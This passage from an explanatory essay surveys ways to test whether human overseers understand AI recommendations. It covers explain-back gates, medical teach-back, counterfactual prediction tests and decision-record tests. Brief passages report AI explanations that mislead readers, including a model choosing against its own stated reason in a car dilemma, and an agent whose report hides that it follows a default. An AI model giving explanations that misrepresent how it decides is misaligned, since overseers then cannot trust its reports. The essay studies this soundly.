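| No AI | 65.2% | 88 minutes | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92.4% | 48 minutes | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
| AI with the gate | 89.1% | 65 minutes | 10 of 26 (38.5%) |

The two AI groups built applications of similar quality, but 77% of participants with unrestricted AI failed the repair, compared with 39% of those who had to explain. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points. Assignment was random, though, so this is decent evidence that the gate helped people repair this bug.

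Why the gate helped is less clear. Research on learning has found that people learn material better when they explain it as they go than when they only study it (the self-explanation effect), and Sankaranarayanan argues that the gate made participants explain as they went. Some people do this without a gate. The six participants with unrestricted AI who managed the repair had asked the AI for an average of 4.2 explanations each, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, found something similar in the diaries of 207 students. One student rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it.

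But the gate also slowed people down, and Sankaranarayanan concedes that the delay itself may have contributed. The gate's question may also have helped, because it asked about state updates and the bug was in how the program updated its state. Of the gated participants who fixed the bug, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the gate. A bug in the timetable-clash feature might have produced a smaller difference.

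All of this concerns the gate as a treatment that improves people's understanding. The experiment offers much less evidence on whether the gate also works as a test, so that an examiner can use a pass to identify who understands. Participants had to pass in order to use the AI's code, and the grader coached them until they did. If everyone eventually passes, the pass rates *t* and *f* in the earlier formula are both 1, and the chance that someone who passed understands is just *b*, the share who understand. The coaching may well have raised *b*, but passing did not separate those who understood from those who did not.

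Ten people passed the gate repeatedly and then could not repair their own program. Some of them probably passed without understanding their code. Sankaranarayanan singles out one participant, P-55, for gaming the system with mostly circular explanations. But an unknown number of the ten may have understood their code and failed for other reasons, such as running out of time or being poor at finding bugs. In the group without AI, eight people failed to repair programs they had written themselves, though the comparison is rough because those participants had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out.

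To protect privacy, the software recorded the length and score of each explanation written at the gate but discarded the text, so nobody can check whether passing answers showed understanding or whether GPT-4o was lenient. The one passing answer in the paper is labelled "Level 3" but scored 5 out of 5, which gives some reason to doubt the grading. The software had several defences against inserting code without passing the gate, but the paper describes none against asking Claude for an explanation and typing it into the box.

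The software recorded scores and numbers of attempts, but the paper does not report whether participants who passed at the first attempt were better at the repair, which is the result an examiner would most like to see. A cleaner experiment would have everyone explain once, without coaching, and let them all continue whatever their score. If those with higher scores then repaired their programs more often, an individual's score would help predict success at the repair.

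### Teach-back with patients

Medicine has used explain-back for much longer, under the name teach-back, though for a different purpose. AHRQ tells clinicians that it is a check on how well they explained something, not a test of the patient. If the patient gets something wrong, the clinician explains it another way and asks again, until the patient can describe it correctly. Like the gate, teach-back therefore improves understanding as well as checking it.

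Most of the research concerns the treatment. In *Teach-back*, Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020) took it as established that the method improves patients' knowledge and ability to look after themselves, and looked mainly at how to introduce it into practice. More recent reviews are more cautious. In *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026) found nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was that parents measured out their children's medicine more accurately. The reviewers rated the evidence for this as moderately certain and the evidence on parents' knowledge of medicines as low in certainty. They considered none of the main outcomes to be at low risk of bias. They also cite a 2026 meta-analysis of trials with adult patients and their carers, which found no consistent effect on knowledge,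 although patients became more confident and followed health advice better.

Even the benefit for dosing may not be due to teach-back. In one trial with 198 carers of young children, clinicians combined teach-back with pictures of the doses and a demonstration, and had the carers demonstrate the dose themselves. Any of these could have reduced the errors. Only one of the nine trials came close to isolating teach-back. In that trial, 85 carers received advice with visual aids on how much toothpaste to use for a small child, and about half of them also received teach-back. The two groups did not differ significantly in how close they came to the right amount.

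Much of the knowledge measured in these trials is also closer to recall than to understanding. One tested whether parents knew the safe dose of a common painkiller two to seven days after an emergency visit. A parent can remember the number of millilitres without knowing why doubling it would be dangerous. This hardly matters if the child gets the right dose, but the medical director needs the reasons for the verdict and can look up the numbers. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a review of research on heart patients, found more consistent improvements in knowledge, understanding, self-care and adherence to treatment than in hospital readmission and other clinical outcomes.

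Restating an instruction does not guarantee even practical understanding. MDedge's *literacy affects drug label reading* reports a study in which patients read the label "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". While 84% could state the instruction correctly, fewer knew how many pills that came to. Even among those with adequate literacy, only 80% counted out the right number. A patient who can say "two tablets twice daily" but doesn't count out four is a simple case of a false pass. AHRQ's remedy is the show-me method, in which the clinician hands over the pills and asks the patient to demonstrate. The closest equivalent for an argument is to have the director apply it to a case that the report does not discuss.

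The trials compare patients who received teach-back with patients who did not, so they can't show how much a clinician learns from a particular patient's good answer. Clinicians also often lack an agreed way to score such answers. In dentistry, according to *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, they have no standard, objective method for judging comprehension.

### Passing without understanding

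The easiest way to cheat is to paraphrase. If the report states that patients were equally ill in both periods, the director can say that "the two groups were comparable in severity". This meets the requirement to use her own words, but she could say it without understanding how the claim supports the verdict. AHRQ warns that patients who parrot the clinician's words may not have understood, but a grader who checks only for copied wording won't catch someone who paraphrases without understanding. It works better to ask what would follow if the groups had not been comparable, because the report may contain no answer to reword.

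Stock phrases are harder to deal with because they sound like expertise. "Correlation is not causation", "there may be confounding factors" and "we should interpret the findings with caution" fit almost any report on a hospital. A lenient grader could take them for a discussion of limitations and award a 4. To prevent this, the grader can give no credit for a sentence that would fit a different report equally well. If the director mentions confounding factors, the examiner can ask her to name one and say whether it would have raised or lowered the death rate. Sarne and colleagues tied each question to particular lines of the student's program and had staff remove topics that students could address from the assignment instructions alone.

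An AI-written answer can satisfy all of these requirements. *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2026) proposes several defences for programming courses. The examiner asks what values a program produces from randomly chosen inputs, has the student reason through the program one step at a time, and follows up vague answers with narrower questions. The student can't rely on an explanation prepared beforehand, but a student with an AI open during the test can still copy its replies, since a capable AI will answer specific questions as readily as general ones. The paper describes unsupervised use as better suited to practice. For the medical director, randomly changed figures have the same merits and weakness, and they also turn the explain-back test into a prediction test.

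Supervision deals with this more directly. Students in Sarne and colleagues' course could use AI to write their programs, but they took the examination in a recorded room, where they had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions. Their scores were almost unrelated to the quality of the code they had submitted (a correlation of −0.07, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but rose with their average grades across their degree (0.42). One would expect this if many students could hand in good code without understanding it. But students with high average grades may also write better answers, and Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared the AI's grades with those of human examiners. Students can still rehearse, so a recorded room works best with questions they can't foresee. Live questioning of a whole team, as in a comprehension audit, also relies on supervision and unforeseeable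 questions.

Finally, the grader may be too lenient. Suppose it passes 20% of the answers given by people who don't understand. If they can keep trying, and each attempt has the same chance of passing, 49% pass within three attempts and 67% within five, even if they learn nothing. Coaching makes this worse when the grader's hints contain the answer. An examiner who wants to coach people can grade their first answer, then help them, and then test them again with a new question. She can also check the grader by submitting some bad answers, such as a page of stock phrases, and counting how many pass.

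Averaging can hide a failure within one test as well as across several. One of Sarne and colleagues' students could not explain a command that ended a loop in the student's own program, and insisted that the loop kept running, but still scored 69 out of 100 on the examination. Perhaps the other answers were better, but a verdict may depend on a single step. For the sepsis report, the grader could pass the director only if the director gets the point about equally ill patients right.

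### Failing despite understanding

An experienced statistician who understands the sepsis argument might say only, "It's a fair comparison and the effect is big enough to matter." By "fair" she means that the patients were equally ill and that several other conditions were met, which she considers too obvious to mention. A strict grader would give her a 2. If asked "What makes it fair?", she could probably explain, while someone who had picked up the phrase from the report would struggle. A neutral follow-up can therefore reduce both false fails and false passes, which makes it the most valuable part of the procedure.

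Sarne and colleagues built several other protections into their examination. Forgetting a variable's name, or answering correctly in more general terms, could not bring a student's score below 4. A short but correct answer earned at least 3. The AI grader had instructions to favour the student where an answer was ambiguous and to mark the answer given without expecting a fuller one. Students could choose between Hebrew and English, and those entitled to extra time received it automatically. They typed their answers, so they could revise them before submitting. Most of these protections would suit overseers too, especially those working in a second language.

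The instruction to mark the answer given matters even more for a verdict than for a program, because there may be several good arguments for the same recommendation. The director might say that deaths from sepsis fell while deaths from other causes stayed the same, so a general improvement in the hospital can't explain the fall. If she has the figures to support this, her argument is better than the report's, but a grader looking for the phrase "equally ill" would fail her. However, she has not shown that she understands the report's argument, and she might not notice if it were wrong. The examiner should give her credit for her own argument and then ask about the report's.

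Resentment can also spoil an answer. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* found seven studies of teach-back in which patients understood and remembered more but were less satisfied, and in one of them patients found it condescending. A senior doctor may well feel the same when a junior auditor asks for an explanation of a report "in your own words", and reply in half a sentence. AHRQ suggests that clinicians present the exercise as a check on their own explanation. Similarly, an examiner can honestly tell the director that the test may also reveal a badly written report.

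Any leniency toward people who explain badly also helps some people who don't understand. Take again a group of 1,000 overseers, half of whom understand the verdict. Suppose a strict grader passes 70% of those who understand and 10% of those who don't, or 350 and 50 overseers. A generous grader passes 95% and 40%, or 475 and 200 overseers. A pass from the strict grader is more trustworthy, because 88% of those who pass understand the verdict, compared with 70% for the generous grader. But the strict grader also fails 150 people who understand, while the generous one fails 25. The strict grader is the better choice if failing only means another conversation about the report. But if overseers who fail lose the authority to approve verdicts, the hospital could lose many good overseers because they explain themselves poorly.

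## Predicting how the verdict changes when the facts change

In a prediction test, the overseer predicts what the verdict would be if the facts were different, so rewording the report isn't enough to pass. The examiner writes a set of changes to the facts, called perturbations, collects a prediction for each (ideally with a sentence saying why), and counts how many are correct.

For the sepsis report, some of the most revealing changes to the facts concern which patients the hospital counted. An alert may lead staff to diagnose mild cases they would previously have missed. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 later patients were such cases, and that 10 of them died. Only the other 4,000 are comparable to the earlier patients, and 315 of those died, or 7.9%. That is barely below the 8.0% rate before the alert, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall figures are still 8.0%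 and 6.5%, so a director who knows only that deaths fell would still recommend the alert.

The table shows a possible set of six questions. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the facts | Death rates before and after | Do the figures still support the alert? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 of the later patients were mild cases whom staff would not have counted before, and 10 of them died | 8.0% and 7.9% among comparable patients | No |
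| Both periods included 1,000 mild cases, and 10 of them died each time | 8.0% and 6.5% (9.8% and 7.9% without the mild cases) | Yes |
| Each period had only 50 patients, and 4 died before the alert and 3 after | 8.0% and 6.0% | No |
| Each period had 10,000 patients, and 800 died before the alert and 650 after | 8.0% and 6.5% | Yes |
| In the same month, the hospital began giving antibiotics sooner for reasons unrelated to the alert | 8.0% and 6.5% | No |
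| The alert made a different sound | 8.0% and 6.5% | Yes |

No simple rule gives the right answer in all six rows. Mild cases overturn the recommendation in one row but not in the next, because they distort the comparison only if one period has more of them. The antibiotics row keeps the original death rates, but the argument fails because the antibiotics could explain the fall in deaths.

The examiner can also ask for a quantity, which is harder to guess than a yes or no. If 1% of mild cases die, how many of the later patients would have to be mild for the improvement to disappear? The answer is about 1,070. The director doesn't need to do the algebra. An answer of "around a thousand" would show that she has a good sense of how fragile the comparison is. The examiner should ask this before the question about 1,000 mild cases, because that question gives the answer away.

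### What the AI would say and what the evidence would support

An examiner can ask the overseer whether the AI would still make its recommendation given the new facts (the AI question) or whether those facts would still justify it (the evidence question). The answers usually agree if the AI is good, but differ when it makes a mistake.

Suppose the examiner gives the AI the figures with the 1,000 mild cases, and it still recommends keeping the alert. A director who has read dozens of its reports may get the AI question right because she knows it almost always recommends keeping equipment, but she might still get the evidence question wrong. A statistician who has never used the AI would see that the evidence no longer supports the alert, but she might get the AI question wrong by expecting the AI to recommend against keeping it. Someone who answers both correctly knows that she should overrule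 the AI here.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that people can get better at predicting an AI while getting worse at noticing its mistakes. In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't.

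The formula may have distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments. In another, people who saw the formula corrected the mistakes better than before, perhaps because they had first estimated every price on their own. An examiner could therefore ask the evidence question before revealing what the AI would say.

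The evidence question is the better test of whether the director understands the verdict. The AI question comes closer to testing knowledge of a system's capacities and limitations, which is the main concern of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Most of the research uses the AI question, partly because researchers can easily get the right answers by running the AI again on the changed input, whereas somebody has to work out the right answer to the evidence question. We therefore know more about how well people predict AI systems than about how well they can follow an AI's argument when the facts change.

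### Counterfactual simulatability

AI researchers call a changed input a counterfactual. An AI is counterfactually simulatable if a person who has seen its answer to one question can predict its answers to altered versions of that question. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured this for simple classifiers, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for explanations in ordinary language. In an example from the second paper, an AI answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

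In a slightly simplified version of their notation, a model receives an input *x* and produces an output *o*(*x*) and an explanation *e*. A person reads all three, and *h*(*x′*) is the output that the person then infers for a counterfactual *x′*. If the person can't infer any output, the counterfactual is unsimulatable, and *h*(*x′*) = ⊥. For instance, "omnivores can eat meat" does not help anyone predict whether the AI thinks pigs can use chopsticks. The set *C\** contains the counterfactuals that remain after the researchers discard the unsimulatable ones. Chen and colleagues then define two measures:

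precision = the share of *x′* in *C\** for which *h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)

generality = 1 − the average of *α*(*x′*, *x″*) over all pairs in *C\**

Here *α* is the similarity between two counterfactuals, such as the proportion of words they share. Suppose a reader can infer answers to eight of ten follow-up questions, and the AI gives the answer the reader inferred for six of those eight, so the precision is 75%. Generality is high if the eight questions differ widely. "Keep an alert if deaths fall among equally ill patients" applies to many hospitals and illnesses, so it is more general than "keep this alert because deaths fell from 8.0% to 6.5%".

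Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Average precision was about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. How convincing the director finds a report is therefore weak evidence of how well she could predict the AI.

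Chen and colleagues use precision to grade the explanation. They take the reader's inference as the standard and check whether the AI's behavior matches it, whereas an examiner has to grade the reader. The difference matters because a misleading explanation can make a good overseer fail. If the AI behaves as its explanation implies on only 80% of the questions, an overseer who reasons perfectly from that explanation will score about 80% on the AI question, though she could still score 100% on the evidence question.

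*Would this change your answer?* (2026) automates this kind of testing with CHIVE, a system that searches an AI's responses for unexpected behaviour, proposes an explanation and tests it by editing the prompt. For example, if misleading parameter names caused an error in some code, renaming the parameters should prevent it. An examiner could use a similar tool to learn which facts in a report affect the AI's recommendation.

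### Tests with and without the explanation

Someone may predict an AI's answers well without having learned anything from its explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore tested people in two phases. In phase 1, participants saw a starter question, the AI's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the AI's answer to the follow-up. In phase 2, they also saw the AI's explanation. The gain from the explanation is

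ΔAccuracy = accuracy in phase 2 − accuracy in phase 1.

The starter questions came from the collection of yes-or-no questions that Chen and colleagues had used. Hong and Roth had three language models write follow-ups, and also made four more types of follow-up by changing the starter question. The human study used 50 items, each with seven follow-ups. Its 28 participants had to predict what "the robot" (GPT-4) would answer, even if they thought that answer was wrong. They had to choose yes or no every time, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and write a short justification.

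| Type of follow-up | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip (changes an assumed fact) | Whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the sea, then the same with the sea 4,000 metres higher | 36% | 40% |
| Contextualization (adds information) | Whether an animal is a good pet, then the same for an animal described as a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
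| Lexical substitution (swaps a key term) | Whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment (strengthens or weakens a word such as "all") | Whether all birds fly, then some birds | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each type, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could be chance. But the explanations made participants much more confident in their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38.

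Presupposition flips are the follow-ups most like the perturbations in a prediction test, since they change a fact and ask what follows. Participants did worse than chance on them, with or without the explanation. One reason may be that explanations often did not mention the fact that changed. Participants' justifications suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the follow-up. According to Hong and Roth, explanations sometimes led people to drop a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the AI's answer. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the AI would call police work dangerous.

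Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models in place of people, and the explanations raised accuracy much more. Averaged over the types of follow-up, accuracy rose by about 0.30 for a weaker judge (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 0.15 for a stronger one (GPT-4.1), compared with 0.02 for people. But the comparison is unfair, because the judges could decline to answer and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as wrong. In one typical condition, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, while its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain half as large. The judges' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about half for random answers. Studies that use only language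 models as predictors are therefore weak evidence about overseers.

The judges also tended to assume that the AI would repeat its original answer. Hong and Roth measured this as the share of predictions that matched the answer to the starter question. Explanations mostly reduced this share. The reduction was largest when the original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, at 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4's explanations. People could take the same shortcut, and the study's instructions listed "same conditions" as a typical reason to expect the same answer. Someone who always predicted the original answer would have been right about 54% of the time across the full set of questions, not far below the 61% that people scored without explanations.

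### Newer models and longer answers

More recent AI systems seem to give explanations that help predict their answers in similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases were short profiles of people, and the AI had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. The second profile in each pair differed from the first in one or two facts, and both came from real datasets so that the changes would be realistic. Five smaller language models predicted each AI's second answer, with and without seeing its explanation of the first.

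Since a predictor that is already 90% accurate can gain at most ten points, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations corrected 11% to 37% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. The same formula gives only about 5% for the people in Hong and Roth's study. The two studies used different questions and AI systems, so this doesn't show that language models learn more from explanations than people do.

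Much of the benefit may come from information about the subject rather than anything specific to the AI. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different AI that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by less for the others. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth found the same pattern with questions about short passages of text. One model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 percentage points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18, about three quarters as much.

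In their earlier work, Hong and Roth had found that explanations written after the answer did as well as step-by-step reasoning. In the June study, however, step-by-step reasoning improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points and explanations written afterwards by only 3 to 4. A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence from the passage improved them by 10 to 17 points, but the improvement was only about 2 points when a language model rewrote that evidence more fluently. For a hospital, this suggests that the director may learn more from the evidence and the steps of the argument than from a polished summary. But the predictor was again a language model, and each "counterfactual" was another question about the same passage, with no facts changed.

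Many verdicts are longer than a yes or no. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, adapted the method to free text. They broke each explanation into small points and counted how many of the points a reader would expect in the AI's next answer appeared there. For news summaries, 81% to 89% appeared, compared with only 51% to 59% for medical advice. The researchers suggest that a small change in a medical question can rightly change the advice. An AI might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but to stop taking a caffeine supplement if they mention having just started one.

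The medical figure is less reliable than the one for news. The language model broke up only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, and the explanation fully applied to only 52 of the 90 medical counterfactuals. Still, the method suggests a prediction test that is much harder to pass by guessing than a yes-or-no question. The examiner could tell the director about the mild cases and ask her to list the points that a revised report should contain, such as a comparison that leaves those cases out.

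### Scoring well without understanding

The easiest way to score well without understanding the verdict is to always predict that it will not change. If 16 of 20 perturbations leave the verdict unchanged, this strategy scores 80%. On a balanced set, in which ten perturbations overturn the verdict and ten do not, it scores 50%. Hase and Bansal chose their perturbations so that each had an even chance of leaving the AI's prediction unchanged. With a balanced set of 20 questions and a pass mark of 15, an overseer who guesses at random has about a 2% chance of passing.

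If a balanced set isn't practical, the examiner can calculate accuracy separately for perturbations that change the verdict and for those that don't, then average the two. Someone who always answers "no change" scores 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, for an average of 50%.

Even when the answers are balanced, a superficial feature can give them away. Suppose every perturbation that overturns the sepsis verdict alters a number, and every perturbation that leaves it unchanged alters something like the alert's sound. The director can then score 100% by answering "change" whenever she sees a new number. Pairs of questions that look alike but have opposite answers, such as the two about mild cases, prevent this.

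Another shortcut is to rely on one's own knowledge of the subject. Mayne and colleagues give the example of an AI that compares the weights of a hummingbird (2 grams) and a pea (1 gram) and says the hummingbird is heavier. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A person who knows that the bill weighs a gram will probably predict the AI's answer, but someone who doesn't may fail even if they understood the explanation equally well. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to follow the AI's explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, but an examiner can't easily check whether an overseer has done so.

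Testing the overseer before and after she reads the reasons can show how much she already knew. If the director gets 18 of 20 right both times, she may be an excellent overseer, but the test gives no evidence that she understood the AI's argument. Gains are a noisy measure for one person, though. A single extra right answer, taking her from 18 to 19, gives her a normalised gain of 50%. Questions that depend on details of the report, such as how the hospital decided which patients to count, may work better because general medical knowledge isn't enough to answer them.

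The report may also reveal the answer. If it contains the sentence "This recommendation would not hold if the later patients were less ill", the director can simply look up the answer to the question about mild cases. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a more direct version of this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their predictor had to work out the AI's answer to the same question the explanation was about, and explanations often restate the answer. They estimated that even explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

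Their solution is to sort the questions into two groups. A question is "leaking" if the predictor can get the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. Within each group, they calculate the average gain from adding the explanation to the question, and then they average the two gains with equal weight:

LAS = (gain on leaking questions + gain on non-leaking questions) / 2.

Suppose that 90 of 100 questions leak, and that the explanation raises accuracy by 30 percentage points on those but doesn't change it on the other ten. The ordinary gain is 27 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is 15, because the ten non-leaking questions count as much as the 90 leaking ones. But with only ten questions in one group, a couple of lucky answers could change the adjusted score a lot.

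An examiner can adapt this by asking a colleague with no medical or statistical training to search the report for the answers. Any question the colleague gets right by finding the relevant sentence is a weak test of the director's understanding, so the examiner should replace it or score it separately.

An overseer can learn the AI's habits, as the director does when she notices that it almost always recommends keeping equipment. This helps only with the AI question. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of cases in which the AI was right and wrong, to guard against the opposite shortcut of giving the true answer and assuming that the AI will agree. An examiner can include perturbations on which the AI gets the evidence wrong, and ask both questions about each. An overseer who knows only the AI's habits will tend to get the evidence question wrong, and one who assumes that the AI is always right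 will get at least one of the two wrong.

None of this helps if the director can use the AI during the test, because the AI's replies are the correct answers to the questions about the AI.

### When the AI is inconsistent

An overseer who understands the verdict can fail the AI question because the AI behaves erratically. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to exactly the same input, so researchers should not treat a single run as definitive. Even small changes in wording can affect the answer. If the examiner rephrases half the report while adding the mild cases, the AI may change its recommendation because of the phrasing, so she should change only the wording that states the fact.

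To estimate how much inconsistency in a model's answers limits prediction, Mayne and colleagues ran two of their models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that knows each model's most likely answer to every question. This predictor would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so inconsistency explained less than half of the shortfall.

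The AI's inconsistency can still decide whether an individual overseer passes. Suppose the AI gives its usual recommendation 80% of the time on each of 20 questions, and the examiner runs it once per question to make the answer key. An overseer who correctly predicts the usual recommendation every time will score 16 on average. If the pass mark is 17, she has a 59% chance of failing. The examiner can avoid this by running the AI 20 times on each question and dropping any question on which its answers vary much. Alternatively, the examiner can keep those questions and ask how often the AI would recommend keeping the alert. "About half the time" may be the best possible answer, and an overseer who gives it knows not to rely on a single report.

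Repeated runs don't help when an AI consistently acts against its own explanation. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The AI chose to go straight and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When they swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again. Across the models for which they give figures, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. If every competent person who takes the test gets the same question about the AI wrong, the examiner should suspect the explanation before the test-takers.

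The AI's inconsistency can't affect the evidence question, but the examiner's answer key may be wrong or too narrow. If the director is told about the mild cases, she might say that the hospital should keep the alert anyway, because it costs little and other hospitals have had good results with it. That may be sensible, and it doesn't mean she has missed the problem with the comparison. The examiner should ask separately whether these figures still show a benefit and whether she would keep the alert, and grade only the first answer.

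## Testing whether the written reasons let a reader predict the decision

An overseer can fail a test of understanding because the report left out the reasons for its verdict. If the sepsis report recommended keeping the alert "after careful review of the evidence" and gave no other reason, even a diligent medical director could not work out when the recommendation would fail. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a test for this problem that scores the written record of a decision, not the overseer who reads it. A record does well if someone who took no part in the decision can use it to predict what the AI would choose under changed circumstances. Lumbroso calls this a reconstruction test, but "record test" avoids confusion with tests in which a person rebuilds an argument from memory.

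### Decisions that could have gone otherwise

Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval "invariant to content", meaning it would have come whatever the content. A quick approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because a director who signs within a second may have studied the report the night before. Her approval is a rubber stamp if she would also have signed a report recommending the opposite.

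An AI's choices can have the same defect. Suppose, to adapt an example of Lumbroso's, that two AI coding agents each report that they resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The first kept it because the older version relied on a part of the program that no longer exists. The second always keeps the newer version. Their reports are identical, but only the first agent would have kept the older version if the newer one had been broken.

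Lumbroso argues that anyone who chooses A over B for a reason depends on something that could turn out to be false. If a record names no condition that would defeat the choice, and a reader can't work one out from the reasons, then either the choice had no reason of its own, as when someone accepts a default, or it had a reason that the record leaves out. An outsider can't tell which. So the record of every consequential choice should include the condition that would have changed it, in a form that a third party can test. A choice with several good reasons may survive the loss of any one of them, so the record should also specify whether the condition would reverse the choice or only reopen it.

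Lumbroso's example of decisions made without required reasons is felony sentencing in Virginia, where a risk score led to a recommendation that some nonviolent offenders avoid prison. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, provided they stayed within the sentencing guidelines. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants. The pattern appeared only in the statistics, because judges did not have to record their reasons for each decision. Lumbroso concedes that requiring reasons might not have narrowed the gap, since people can write reasons to justify what they have already decided.

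### The five parts of a record

Lumbroso illustrates the five parts of his preferred record with an invented decision about how a mobile app should keep users logged in. The app can store a token, a digital pass that saves the user from entering a password each time, or the company's server can keep a list of active sessions and check it at every request.

| Part | What it contains | In the login example |
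| --- | --- | --- |
| Options | The alternatives seriously considered | A: short-lived tokens that the app renews. B: long-lived tokens. C: sessions kept on the server. |
| Recommendation | The choice, and who made it | A |
| Rationale | The reasons that connect the options to the choice | Tokens are standard for mobile apps. A thief could do more damage with B. C is simplest but suits a mobile app poorly. |
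| Confidence | How sure the recommender is, and why | Medium-high. The team has never built the protections that detect a stolen renewal token. |
| Falsifier | What would change the recommendation | If a security review requires that cancelling a login take effect at the next request, or if a website replaces the app, choose C. |

The falsifier is the part that people and AI systems most often get wrong. In a faulty version of the same record, the falsifier is that a mistake would waste a week's work and force every user to log in again. This describes the consequences of changing course but not what would make the change necessary. Lumbroso reports that an audit of ten falsifiers from his own projects found this fault in all of them. For the sepsis alert, "if we are wrong, the hospital will have wasted the licence fee" has the same fault. A version without it is "if the later patients were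 less ill, these figures no longer support the alert".

Organisations outside software seem to omit such conditions too. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 published statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content or accounts. The EU database that holds them has no field for four matters, including what the decision depends on and how to challenge it. Only two statements addressed any of the four in their free text. A compulsory field would not be enough, because software can easily check that a field exists but not that its contents are useful. The basic check for Brandes's own record format accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all blank.

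### From prediction to rerun

In the first step of the record test, a second reader (a person or another AI) receives only the record and a perturbation. The reader predicts whether the choice holds or flips and points to the part of the record that supports the prediction. Lumbroso gives four perturbations for the login example.

| Perturbation | Reader's prediction | Basis in the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
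| P1: a security review requires that cancelling a login take effect at the next request | Flips to C | The falsifier names this condition |
| P2: the company adds a website alongside the app | The choice reopens | The falsifier doesn't mention this, but the rationale relies on there being only a mobile app |
| P3: the team has built the missing protections before | Holds, with more confidence | This removes the doubt given under "confidence" |
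| P4: the app gets a new colour scheme | Holds | Nothing in the record depends on colour |

In the second step, the examiner reruns the AI that wrote the record, using the same version and settings. The AI receives the original brief (the instructions and facts it had when it made the choice) once unchanged and once with the perturbation. It doesn't see the record either time. If it did, it could obey the falsifier, and the test would show only that it can follow an instruction. The examiner then compares the two choices with the reader's prediction.

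| | The choice flips | The choice holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader predicted a flip | The expected change occurred | The expected change is missing |
| Reader predicted a hold | An unexpected change occurred | The choice was stable, as expected |

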